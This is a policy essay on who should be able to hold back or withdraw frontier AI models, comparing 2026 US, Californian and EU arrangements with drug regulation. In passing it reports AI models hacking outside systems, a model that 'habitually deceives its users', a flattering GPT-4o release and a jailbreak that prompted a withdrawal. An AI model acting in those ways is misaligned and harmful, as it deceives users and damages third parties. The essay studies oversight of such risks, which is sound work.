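Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, the Safety Advisory Group only makes recommendations. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive appoints, decides and may accept a risk that the advisers would not. The board can reverse that decision. There is a reasonable argument for this arrangement, since advisers can be wrong and somebody has to weigh a model's dangers against its benefits. But it allows the person responsible for the company's revenue to overrule the safety advisers.

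*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Yet OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after poor alignment tests, so its internal checks can stop a release when the leadership supports them. A veto would make the advisers less dependent on that support. OpenAI's rules for reinforcement learning already let any one of several senior leaders stop a training run, and the company could apply the same rule to releases. At a minimum, it could require leaders who overrule their advisers to give written reasons to the board and the outside evaluators before the release.

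The White House has tried to make such commitments more uniform. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the president's preferred term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. Each company should have internal controls on its models' capabilities and alignment, a team that checks the controls, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses whether they work. A committee of independent board members should receive everyone's reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

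The accord creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Amodei signed it for Anthropic but told reporters it was only "a start". The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that Trump was considering a 10-person board to police AI safety but did not name members.

The companies accepted deadlines in December. According to Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, each company should form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December, and have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* adds that the companies "will aim to" have their board committees review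 compliance by the same date.

Under the accord, a company can hire its auditor a month before it has written the standards, and the board committee could hold its first review before the auditor has tested anything against them. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The accord also has them assess the company's controls, not whether a particular model should be released. It does bring six companies up to a common minimum, and a report to independent directors is harder to suppress than a report to a product team. But each company still hires its own auditor, the arrangement that produced much false reporting in Gujarat.

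### California's duty to publish

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its strictest requirements apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using over 10^26 computing operations. These companies must publish and follow a framework for assessing and limiting catastrophic risk. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and explain the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

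Under SB 53, the company must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. It must also send the office a summary of the catastrophic risks from its internal use of models, normally every three months. This makes SB 53 one of the few laws that cover models the public can't use yet.

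California's SB 53 gives no official the power to hold a model back and does not require an outside audit. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required an outside audit every year, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. SB 53 can affect a release mainly through the company's own commitments. If a company's published framework commits it to withhold any model that fails a test, the state's attorney general can sue the company for releasing one.

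But the company can weaken the promise first, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The maximum penalty is only $1 million per violation. Basu cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's draft share prospectus laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion, more than two million times the maximum fine. Bad publicity, investor lawsuits and the law's whistleblower protections probably influence a company of this size more than the fine does.

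### The European Union's power to withdraw a model

The EU's AI Act provides the strongest formal powers of any arrangement in force. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The developer must then evaluate the model, try to break its safeguards, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the weights. These duties have applied since August 2025, although developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply.

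The Act describes the duties only broadly. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, fills in the details, and developers can sign it to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code, while Meta refused. Signatories decide in advance what level of risk they will accept, and they may release a model only if they judge its risks to be below that level. They must send a full report on the model to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these rules, by the time the model goes on the market, but they don't have to wait for a reply before releasing it.

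The Code normally requires outside evaluation, with two exceptions. A developer can skip it if the new model is at least about as safe as one that has already gone through the process. It can also proceed without outside evaluation if an early search, such as a public call lasting 20 working days, finds no qualified evaluator, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when judging the risk. The second exception is practical, because so few people can do this work, but it means a shortage of evaluators weakens the check without delaying the release. A stricter rule would allow only a limited preview until a qualified evaluator had tested the model.

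The Commission gained enforcement powers over these models on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require a developer to reduce a risk. It can also make the developer restrict the model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. A developer that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must show the company its preliminary findings and hear its reply. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

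The European rules separate these jobs fairly well after a release. The developer and its evaluators test the model, the Commission decides whether to intervene, and a court can review the Commission's actions. Before the release, the developer still sets the level of acceptable risk and decides whether the model meets it. The rules are therefore better at reversing a release than at holding one, but reversal does little once people have copied a model's open weights.

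### Executive Order 14409

The United States has tried to get an earlier look at models without a law requiring it. President Trump planned to sign an order on the subject in May 2026, but called off the ceremony about three hours before it. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, had phoned the president that morning. Sacks reportedly raised the concern that a voluntary review would turn into licensing, slow American companies and let China take the lead.

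Trump signed a revised version of the May draft executive order on 2 June. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR, compares the two texts. The draft allowed the government up to 90 days with a model, and the signed order allows up to 30. Some industry officials had wanted to cut the draft's limit to 14 days. The signed order also adds the Secretary of Commerce to the officials the agencies must consult.

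The shorter window matters partly because reviewers can handle only so many models at once. Frazier and Rozenshtein cite Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, who noted that developers had recently released six models in three months. At that rate, about six reviews would be under way at any time if each took 90 days, and about two if each took 30.

The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs several agencies to build a classified set of tests for advanced cyber capabilities. The NSA director, after consulting other officials, determines which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether its model qualifies, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and help the government choose "trusted partners" to receive it early. The order also directs the Treasury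 to set up a clearinghouse for checking software flaws and distributing patches, which could help with a backlog like the one Project Glasswing created.

The government can have the model for up to 30 days before it goes to other trusted partners. Some reports, including JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models*, describe this period as the 30 days before public release, which would make the process shorter. If the government takes the full 30 days and the partners then have the model for two weeks, the public waits at least 44 days.

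Only cyber capability counts towards the designation. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon, or that habitually deceives its users, would not become a covered model for those reasons. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models, and it gives nobody a right to enforce it in court. It does not cover what happens if a developer releases a worrying model anyway, or if the government says nothing during the 30 days, and it provides no appeal against the NSA director's designation.

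The voluntary framework that the order told agencies to design may contain some of these rules. In early August an official confirmed that the framework was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White House would not say who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). It was still unpublished in October. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) points out that outsiders did not know which models the framework covered, or whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Such a restriction would affect testing by Britain's AI Security Institute.

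Keeping the benchmark secret makes sense, because developers could train their models to do badly on published questions and attackers could learn from the tasks. Secrecy about deadlines, appeals and the criteria for choosing partners is much harder to justify, because a small developer can hardly prepare for a review whose rules only its largest competitors have read. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, describes a coalition of left- and right-wing groups that wants the framework published, and notes that the government largely left open-source developers out of the preview.

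### Whether the voluntary review became a licence

Ten days after Trump signed the order, his Commerce Department imposed export controls that took Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models away from their users. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to trusted partners at the government's request. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that the two events turned a voluntary programme into licensing in practice, because OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic and could not treat the request as optional. It also cites Sam Altman's remark that the limited preview was "bad news" and that OpenAI had planned to launch the model openly.

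People who usually disagree with the Center share this view. The Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning technology think tank, published *What Should Be Done* (2026) on the day the GPT-5.6 preview began. It presents the treatment of both companies as confirming its author's earlier argument that the order would in effect make approval compulsory. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the result "the worst version" of licensing because the government acted against Anthropic after the model was public and without agreed thresholds. It reports that a jailbreak found by Amazon apparently prompted the decision.

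The administration presents its policy as cooperation. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) stresses innovation and the defence of government systems and critical infrastructure. JURIST reports that officials contrasted the Biden administration's top-down approach with Trump's, which they described as working "hand-in-hand with American industry". The administration can also cite the order's clause against licensing. According to Just Security, the president could not lawfully have used this order to impose a permit system, because it relied on no existing statute, and courts would have quickly blocked any attempt.

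The administration is right about what the order says, but its critics better describe how a company would experience it. The government had shown that it could remove a model from the market overnight by other means, and few companies would refuse its next request to find out whether it was truly voluntary. However, two cases in one month are not much evidence of a lasting system, and OpenAI described the GPT-5.6 preview as part of continuing work with the government. The company may have agreed partly because a short preview was a small burden.

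The legal basis for stopping a release is also weaker than the events of June suggest. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog argues that export rules fit this purpose poorly. Those rules can treat giving a foreigner access to technology as an export, but the Commerce Department has said that potential access alone does not count. A Biden-era rule included an export category for model weights, but the Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025. A developer that sued might well win, but by then it could have lost months of sales and its good relations with a government that is also a customer.

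A proper licensing system would at least give a company a published standard, a deadline, a written decision and a right of appeal. The arrangement of June 2026 had the power of a licence but provided none of these. Frazier and Rozenshtein had warned in May that abandoning a formal process would not keep the government out of AI. They thought officials would instead get access through back channels, on terms invented case by case, and would overreact when something went wrong. The government then adopted a formal process but took its most forceful action outside that process.

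The Center gives examples of how a president could abuse such a system. Before an election, officials could secretly name the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner and leave out the Democratic National Committee. They could also hold back one company's model while approving a rival's. The Center offers no evidence that anyone has done either, and it concedes that restricting Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. But it objects that nobody outside the executive branch could tell a legitimate restriction from an abusive one.

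### The NSA's two roles

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the order for letting the NSA director both help set the threshold for a covered model and determine which models cross it. If the benchmark is badly designed, no outside expert can catch the error. There are also no public criteria for choosing trusted partners, so a hospital or bank that the government leaves out can't tell why.

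The NSA is well placed to test models because it knows a great deal about how foreign governments attack networks and can check a model against secret vulnerabilities that no private evaluator is allowed to see. But it also carries out cyber operations and could have uses for a model that is very good at them. That is a good reason for someone else to check its results, though it doesn't mean the NSA would distort them.

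The Federation proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres, such as MITRE's security centre or MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors. These centres already have secure buildings, cleared staff and contracts with the agencies concerned. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a civilian agency, would publish the criteria for trusted partners. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision.

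The proposal would separate testing from deciding and add little delay. But the assessors would depend on the Defense Department for their income, and the department oversees the NSA. The proposal would work better if the centres could also send their findings to somebody outside the department, perhaps a congressional committee with the right clearances.

Reviewing models inside the government also carries a security risk. The Congressional Research Service, which advises members of Congress, warns in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that federal systems could concentrate large amounts of sensitive model details and cyber threat data, which would attract attackers. It also expects participating companies to face more probing questions about their models' design, training data and test results. The answers would help reviewers decide whether to hold a release, but the questions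 give a nervous company a reason to stay out of a voluntary programme.

### Proposals for binding gates

A binding gate in the United States would need a law specifying who may stop a model and on what grounds. Such a law has some unexpected supporters. Frazier and Rozenshtein report that Steve Bannon and more than 60 other figures in Trump's political movement urged him in May to make testing of advanced models mandatory.

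The Center for American Progress wants Congress to give the president a clear but temporary power to restrict a model. The president would have to disclose its use, developers could challenge it in court, and Congress could override it. These safeguards would apply whatever legal authority the president relied on, so a future administration could not avoid them by using export controls. The Center describes two recently introduced bills, the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts to address some of these problems. Its own proposal mainly covers blocking or reversing a release in an emergency, and leaves routine testing of each model to broader rules that Congress would still have to write.

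In June, a bipartisan pair of House members issued a discussion draft of the "Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026". According to the consultancy EY, it would require outside audits of frontier developers, transparency reports, incident reports and whistleblower protections. Compulsory audits would give evaluators the access they now have to negotiate, but would not hold a release unless the law also made the release depend on the result.

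Amodei's proposal of November 2026 comes closer to a gate, because it includes a wait of 60 to 90 days that an agency could extend. The initial wait is automatic for the company, so a weak or overworked agency wouldn't have to justify it. If the agency does nothing, the wait would presumably end on schedule. But the proposal mainly controls the use of AI to build better AI, and a model could complete the wait and still be unsafe for the public.

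OpenAI's proposal for shared safety checks still lacks a threshold, so it is closer to an agreed way of measuring models than to a rule that can block a release. If developers alone fill in the details, they will be writing the standard for their own models. Government and independent evaluators would need a real say in the standard, and someone other than the developers would have to decide when a model had failed.

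### Rules for silence and appeal

A binding gate would need a rule for what happens when the reviewer misses its deadline. If a missed deadline means approval, an understaffed agency will let dangerous models through, and developers will learn to submit them when the agency is busiest. If it means refusal, officials can block a company indefinitely without giving a reason. After the events of June, American developers could reasonably fear automatic refusal more.

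The best default when a review deadline passes without a decision probably depends on how easily the developer could undo the next step. For a move from 100 preview customers to 1,000, silence could count as approval after 30 days, since the developer can still close the accounts. For general availability of a model with dangerous abilities, the case could instead go to a more senior official, who would have to decide in writing within, say, another 14 days. Developers should never publish weights without explicit approval. Medicines regulators also work to review deadlines, and developers would have much less reason to resist a review if they knew how long it could delay them.

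If a model fails a test, it should stay at its current stage while the developer repairs the fault, or go back a stage if the fault is already doing harm. The reviewer should have to identify the failed requirement so that the developer knows what to repair.

Appeals usually protect a company against a wrong refusal. Wrong approvals are at least as dangerous, and the people they harm may not know about them until after the release. If the decision-maker rejects an evaluator's serious finding, the evaluator should therefore be able to appeal to a second body before the model moves to the next stage. A strict time limit would keep appeals from becoming a way to delay every model, and the second body would need members who understand the tests.

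An emergency order has to take effect at once, because an appeal that suspended it would leave the danger in place for weeks. But if the order lasts until the appeal is over, officials can use it to hurt a company they dislike. Both dangers would be limited if the order expired after a short period unless a judge renewed it. The judge may have to examine classified evidence in private, as American judges already do in other national security cases, but the government should still publish its general reasons.

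Whoever can reverse a release should also be able to restrict it without shutting it down. In June, an order aimed at foreigners cut off access to the models for everyone, including defenders who were repairing their software. A better order would specify the dangerous ability or group of users and let the developer disable a tool, tighten a filter or limit access to preview customers again.

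## The record in medicine

Since 1938, American companies have had to submit evidence of safety before selling a new medicine, so medicine offers a long record of what happens when an outside body can hold back a developer's product. *Certified Safe* (2024), which proposes a similar approval process for frontier AI models, recounts the disaster that led to the law. In 1937 the drug company S.E. Massengill sold a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a treatment for strep throat, after testing only its flavour, appearance and fragrance. The liquid contained diethylene glycol, a deadly chemical used as antifreeze. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sent out nearly all its inspectors and chemists to retrieve it, but more than 100 people died.

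The 1938 law gave the FDA only 60 days to block an unsafe drug. In 1962, after thalidomide had caused birth defects, mostly in other countries, Congress extended the limit to 180 days and required trials to show that a drug was effective as well as safe. Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, had rejected the American application for thalidomide.

### How companies test a drug

A company first tests a new drug in the laboratory and on animals, then applies to the FDA to begin trials in people. According to the FDA's *Step 3*, a guide to clinical research, a team including a doctor, a statistician, a chemist and a pharmacologist has 30 days to review the application. The team can impose a "clinical hold" if, for example, the trial would expose volunteers to unreasonable risk or the application has too little information about the dangers. Holds are rare. If the FDA raises no objection within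 the 30 days, the company can begin testing the drug on a few dozen volunteers, but it needs the FDA's explicit approval to sell the drug.

| Phase | Main question | People exposed | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | How much can people tolerate, and what does the drug do in the body? | 20 to 100, often healthy | Several months |
| 2 | Does it seem to work in patients, and what are its side effects? | Up to several hundred | Several months to 2 years |
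| 3 | Does it benefit patients, and does it cause rarer or slower harm? | 300 to 3,000 | 1 to 4 years |
| 4 | What else appears once the drug is on sale? | Several thousand | After approval |

The company designs and pays for the trials, and the FDA gives it wide latitude. The FDA then decides whether the results justify approval. It has traditionally wanted at least two well-controlled trials. In a controlled trial, some patients get the new drug while others get a placebo or an existing treatment, with patients usually assigned at random.

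In many large trials, neither the patients nor their doctors know who is getting the drug, so they can't easily tell whether it is killing people. The company therefore appoints an independent monitoring board of doctors and statisticians, who see the results for each group at intervals agreed beforehand. The board can recommend ending the trial early because the drug is doing harm, because it has no realistic chance of working, or because it works so well that withholding it from patients would be wrong. Early evidence of benefit has to be very strong, since repeated checks raise the risk of a false result, as they do in an AI preview. The board only advises the company, but a company that ignored a warning of serious harm would struggle to justify its decision to the FDA.

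AI developers could copy this arrangement fairly cheaply. A few outsiders could see all the failure and misuse data from a preview as it came in, and could recommend stopping under rules written before the preview began. The launch team would then not be alone in deciding whether a worrying number was just noise.

### What the phases filter out

Wong, Siah and Lo (2018), in *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters*, traced drugs through 185,994 trials between 2000 and 2015, counting each drug as a separate programme for every disease a company tested it against. In programmes run by industry, 66.4% moved from phase 1 to phase 2, 58.3% from phase 2 to phase 3, and 59.0% from phase 3 to approval. The overall rate from phase 1 to approval was 13.8%. Multiplying the three rates gives about 23%, but the overall figure leaves out programmes that were still in trials, many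 of which had already passed a phase or two.

The 13.8% figure depends on the counting method. If a drug had reached phase 3 but the database contained no phase 2 trial, Wong and colleagues assumed it had passed phase 2. The older method, which counts only the transitions that appear in the data, gives an overall rate of 6.9%. In Vivo's *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* gives a similar overall rate of 6.7% for 2014 to 2023, and a success rate of 28% for phase 2, the lowest of any phase. On all these estimates, at least five in six drugs that entered human trials never reached the market for the use being tested.

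Many of the drugs that failed were harmless but useless, and companies dropped others because they no longer expected to make money from them, so the number of failures overstates how many dangerous drugs the gates caught. *Six decades of evidence*, a 2026 response in a dispute over animal testing, attributes about 77% of reported failures to biological factors, which leaves about 23% for other causes. The figures still show that early evidence predicts the final result poorly, even when experienced scientists have staked large sums on it.

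Success rates also vary with the disease, from 3.4% for cancer drugs to 33.4% for vaccines against infectious diseases. Regulators accept severe side effects from a drug that treats a fatal cancer but not from one that treats hay fever. AI gates mostly test for harm and seldom measure benefit, which makes it hard to judge whether a risk is worth taking.

### The TGN1412 trial

Even a very small first stage can go badly wrong if everyone in it is exposed at once. TGN1412 was an antibody that the German company TeGenero hoped would treat autoimmune diseases and a type of cancer. On 13 March 2006 a contractor, Parexel, gave it to six healthy men in a unit at Northwick Park Hospital in London. The dose was 1/500 of one that had proved safe in animals, according to *TGN1412* (Attarwala, 2010).

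According to the Royal Statistical Society's *Report of the Working Party on Statistical Issues in First-in-Man studies* (2007), the first infusion began at 8 a.m. and the sixth at 9 a.m. Attarwala writes that the staff went ahead with the sixth man even though the first was already showing symptoms. The drug had set off a cytokine storm, in which immune cells release large amounts of inflammatory signals. By midnight all six men needed intensive care. They survived, though some had lasting injuries.

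Two outside bodies, Britain's medicines regulator and a local ethics committee, had reviewed the plan and could have refused it. Both knew that a cytokine storm was possible, and an immunologist's response on TeGenero's notepaper had called the risk low. The ethics committee asked how the company had calculated the volunteers' payment and wanted a simpler information sheet. Neither body questioned the short intervals between doses, although longer intervals were the most important safeguard. Their failure is a reason to doubt that an independent reviewer with a veto is enough.

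The Royal Statistical Society recommended that companies justify the interval between volunteers and allow for the time laboratory results take to arrive. CORDIS's *Experts call for tighter safety procedures for human drug trials* reported that a British government expert group wanted only one person to receive the first dose of such a drug, with enough time for a reaction to develop before anyone else received it. The group's chairman, Gordon Duff, told the NZ Herald that if its recommendations had been in place, including a lower dose given more slowly, "one person might have been affected but more mildly".

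European regulators issued new guidance in 2007 and revised it after a volunteer died in a trial in Rennes, France, in 2016. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on strategies to identify and mitigate risks* now tells companies to set limits before a trial starts, including the largest permitted dose increase, the maximum exposure and the rules for stopping. It also warns them not to compromise safety for speed or "for logistical reasons".

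AI developers rarely stagger access within a stage. Anthropic, for instance, announced Mythos Preview for about 50 organisations on a single day. A developer giving an agent a new and risky permission could instead start with one customer and add others only after the monitoring team had examined the logs. How long it should wait depends on how quickly the harm would appear.

Staggering doses by a few hours would not have prevented the harm from fialuridine, an experimental treatment for hepatitis B. Animals had tolerated doses a hundred times higher than people received, and 43 patients had taken it for two or four weeks in a pilot study without obvious liver damage. In the thirteenth week of a phase 2 trial, one patient's liver began to fail. The researchers promptly took all patients off the drug, but seven more developed severe liver damage afterwards. Five died, and the other two survived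 only because they received liver transplants.

### Faults that appear after approval

Even a phase 3 trial is too small to reveal the rarest side effects, and it will miss almost anything that takes ten years to develop. *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds* (Brennan, 2017) describes how Nicholas Downing of Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston and his colleagues measured how often such problems turn up later. They followed 222 drugs that the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010. Over a median of 11.7 years, 71 of the drugs (32%) had at least one new safety event. The 123 events were 3 withdrawals, 61 boxed warnings (the FDA's most prominent kind) and 59 safety communications.

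The median time from approval to the first event was 4.2 years (study abstract in the PCOM Library's *Many Drugs Face Safety Issues After FDA Approval*). Downing said the number of new warnings showed that the FDA took safety seriously throughout a drug's life, but also that many patients had taken the drugs before the risks became clear (Pharmacy Times' *Drug safety concerns often noted after receiving FDA approval*). Both points seem right. Only three of the 222 drugs left the market for safety reasons, so in most cases the FDA had approved a drug that was worth having but whose dangers doctors did not fully know. Withdrawals were somewhat more common in Canada. *How safe are new drugs?* reports 22 among the 528 drugs approved there between 1990 and 2009 (4.2%).

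The best-known failure is the painkiller Vioxx, which the FDA approved in 1999, too early to be included in Downing's study. Millions of people took it. In 2004 its maker, Merck, was running a trial to see whether the drug also prevented growths in the colon. Patients on Vioxx had more heart attacks and strokes than patients on a placebo, so the trial's monitoring board recommended stopping the trial, and Merck withdrew the drug worldwide.

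Heart attacks are common among older people with painful joints, so a doctor who saw one in a patient taking Vioxx had little reason to blame the drug. The extra cases became visible only through a comparison group. Some harms from AI are also hard to detect from individual cases. People become depressed, fall out with their families and write insecure code for reasons unrelated to AI, so a developer cannot tell from user complaints alone whether a model makes these problems more common. The developer could find out by giving a new model to some users at random and comparing them with the rest for months, using measures other than their approval of the model.

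### What deadlines do to reviewers

In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees, and in return the agency promised to decide on most applications by set dates. By 2008 it aimed to decide on 90% of applications within 10 months, or 6 months for priority drugs. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

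Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, and two colleagues then studied the timing of approvals. Between 1993 and 2004, a drug was 3.4 times as likely to win approval in the two months before its deadline as at any other time in the review, Harvard Magazine reported. Approvals had not clustered this way in the four decades before the 1992 law. Drugs approved in the two months before their deadlines, including Vioxx, were withdrawn for safety reasons or given serious warnings at four to five times the rate of drugs approved earlier or later.

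The FDA disputed the finding. Its own figures showed somewhat more withdrawals among drugs approved just before a deadline, but too few to rule out chance. Janet Woodcock, the agency's head of drugs, said the FDA would not approve a drug that wasn't ready, according to CTV News' *FDA deadlines may impact drug safety*. Carpenter's team rechecked its statistics and stood by them.

Drugs approved just before their deadlines had more problems than drugs that missed their deadlines, though the latter were presumably at least as difficult to review. This counts against the explanation that difficult drugs both take longer to review and cause more trouble later. Downing's study also found more safety events among drugs approved close to a deadline. These findings don't prove that reviewers cut corners, because deadlines weren't assigned at random, but the pattern is hard to dismiss.

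For AI, this complicates the argument for firm review deadlines, which protect developers from open-ended delay. A government reviewer with 30 days to examine a model is under much more pressure than an FDA reviewer with 10 months. Carpenter and his colleagues argued that hiring more staff would have made reviews just as efficient without the added risk (Psychiatric Times). An AI regulator could also hire more staff, and let reviewers extend a deadline once if they explained in writing what they still needed to check.

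### Approval on provisional evidence

For serious diseases, the FDA can grant a drug accelerated approval based on an early sign of benefit, such as a shrinking tumour, before anyone knows whether patients live longer. The company must then run further trials to confirm the benefit. Many AI developers do something similar when they release a model on incomplete evidence and promise to keep studying it.

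*Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval*, published in January 2026, follows 52 new cancer drugs that received accelerated approval between 2011 and 2020. For their original use, 33 had gained full approval, 11 had been withdrawn and 8 still had only accelerated approval. The FDA took safety action, typically a new warning, on 36 of the 52, and the first action came a median of 2.2 years after approval. Only two drugs left the market for safety reasons.

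On the whole, this is a respectable result. Most of the drugs earned full approval, and cancer patients got them years sooner. The high rate of safety actions also partly reflects continued study. Of the drugs that earned full approval, 79% had a safety action, compared with 55% of those later withdrawn, although with so few drugs the difference could be due to chance.

The weak point of accelerated approval is the follow-up trial meant to confirm that the drug works. Once a drug is on sale, patients have little reason to join a study in which they might get a placebo, and the company has little reason to hurry a trial that could force the drug off the market. Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, received accelerated approval in 2011. Results from its follow-up trial, reported in 2019, showed that it didn't work, but it stayed on the market until 2023. By then, Congress had given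 the FDA power to require that a follow-up trial be under way before the agency grants accelerated approval.

Most approvals of every kind now come with follow-up obligations. Of 110 new drugs the FDA approved between 2009 and 2012, 88% had at least one required later study, according to *Postmarketing commitments for novel drugs and biologics*. *Analysis of Postapproval Clinical Trials of Therapeutics* describes a broader shift at the FDA towards gathering evidence throughout a drug's life, along with more approvals based on fewer and shorter trials.

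An AI regulator that allows a wider release on provisional evidence should learn from Makena and require that the follow-up study has already started. It should also set a date when the wider access will end unless the study has produced good results. Without such a date, the developer gains from every delay. The date would also spare the regulator from proving that a popular product should be withdrawn.

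### Whether testing keeps useful drugs from patients

Critics of the FDA argue that people die while waiting for drugs that work. These deaths are much less visible than deaths from a bad drug, because nobody can identify the patients an unapproved drug would have saved. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that the 1962 law had cut the number of new drugs by more than half without noticeably improving their quality. Phase 3 alone takes one to four years, so even a drug that passes every test reaches most patients late.

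The faster reviews after 1992 offer a rough test of the argument. The economist Tomas Philipson and his colleagues estimated that the faster reviews brought benefits worth well over 100,000 years of life, while drugs approved under the new system and later withdrawn for safety caused the loss of at most about 56,000. The benefit figure converts economic gains into years of life, so it depends on what people would pay for the drugs as well as on how well the drugs worked. Still, the comparison suggests that the FDA had been too slow. Carpenter's findings do not contradict this, since shorter reviews can do good overall even if the rush before each deadline does harm.

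Most drugs that enter trials fail. Without trials, patients would mostly get drugs that don't work, along with side effects and bills, and doctors would have trouble identifying the few that do work. The history since 1992 is therefore a better argument for funding enough reviewers than for weakening the tests. It also shows why a regulator should count the harm caused by delay, which an agency blamed only for bad approvals is likely to neglect.

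### Proposals for drug-style regulation of AI

*He Helped Create Modern AI* (Shibu, 2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, called in October 2026 for an FDA-style approval system for AI. He pointed out that a company has to convince the FDA before it can sell a new drug, which takes about a billion dollars' worth of work. AI should face at least that, he said, according to IT之家's *AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (2026). He made the remarks shortly after OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra over its own safety tests.

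*Certified Safe* works out such a system in more detail, though it borrows mostly from aircraft certification. A developer planning to use more than a set amount of computing power would need permission before training began. During training, the regulator would list the requirements for release and the developer would plan an experiment to meet each one. The model could go on sale only after meeting every requirement, with conditions on how people could use it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests introducing such a system gradually. Companies would first share their own test results, then independent bodies would repeat the testing, and eventually regulators could refuse permission to release a high-risk model or ask for more safeguards, training or tests.

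*Certified Safe* acknowledges that a company might use a model internally without approval, that a threshold based on computing power might cover harmless models, and that the paperwork might slow American developers. The hardest problems are specifying the criteria a safe model must meet and designing experiments to test whether it meets them. Drug regulators can count deaths and measure liver function, while AI evaluators still disagree about how to test for deception. A regulator that demanded proof of safety today would have to reject nearly every capable model or knowingly accept weak evidence.

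American policy may also be moving away from the medical model. In July 2026 the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* predicted that the industry and the administration could soon agree on a regulator modelled on FINRA, a private body that oversees American brokerage firms under government supervision. FINRA mainly writes rules for firms and inspects them, and doesn't put each product they sell through anything like a clinical trial.

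### How far the comparison holds

A pill's ingredients stay the same after approval, so evidence from phase 3 still applies to the pills that a pharmacy sells ten years later. AI developers often change their models, tools and system prompts, and OpenAI replaced the shelved GPT-6.1 with a new model within about two months. A model that spent four years in phase 3 would be out of date by the end. An AI regulator could copy the order of the phases and the rules set in advance for stopping a trial, but copying the timetable would in effect ban new models.

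Patients also don't search for ways to make a drug more harmful to others. The people in a phase 3 trial resemble later patients reasonably well, and one patient's bad reaction does not spread to the next, whereas a jailbreak spreads among users and may hurt people who have never used the model. Volunteers in a drug trial accept a risk to their own health, but a hospital hit by an AI-assisted cyberattack has not agreed to the risk. For these dangers, a regulator would learn more from expert attacks on the safeguards than from a larger trial.

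The FDA approves a drug for particular uses, whereas developers release general-purpose models for almost anything. Requiring a separate evaluation before a model gets each new permission would reduce this problem. Doctors can legally prescribe most drugs for unapproved uses, and AI users would certainly try to use models in unapproved ways too, but a developer can block a model's access to a tool more easily than the FDA can monitor every prescription.

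Faults are usually much easier to correct in a hosted AI model than in a drug. *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* reports a median of 10 years from launch to first withdrawal for withdrawn drugs introduced after 1960. OpenAI began rolling back its flattering version of GPT-4o within four days of starting to release it. When a fault is visible and its effects are mild, that difference justifies much lighter testing than a drug gets. But quick reversal offers little protection against a harm that looks like ordinary bad luck, as the harm from Vioxx did, because a developer can only reverse a release after someone has noticed the problem.

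In 1937, FDA inspectors could track down and seize the remaining bottles of poisoned medicine. No agency could do that with an open-weight model that thousands of people had downloaded and copied, so publishing the weights of a dangerous model should require stronger evidence than selling a drug.

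## The record in aviation, nuclear power and driverless cars

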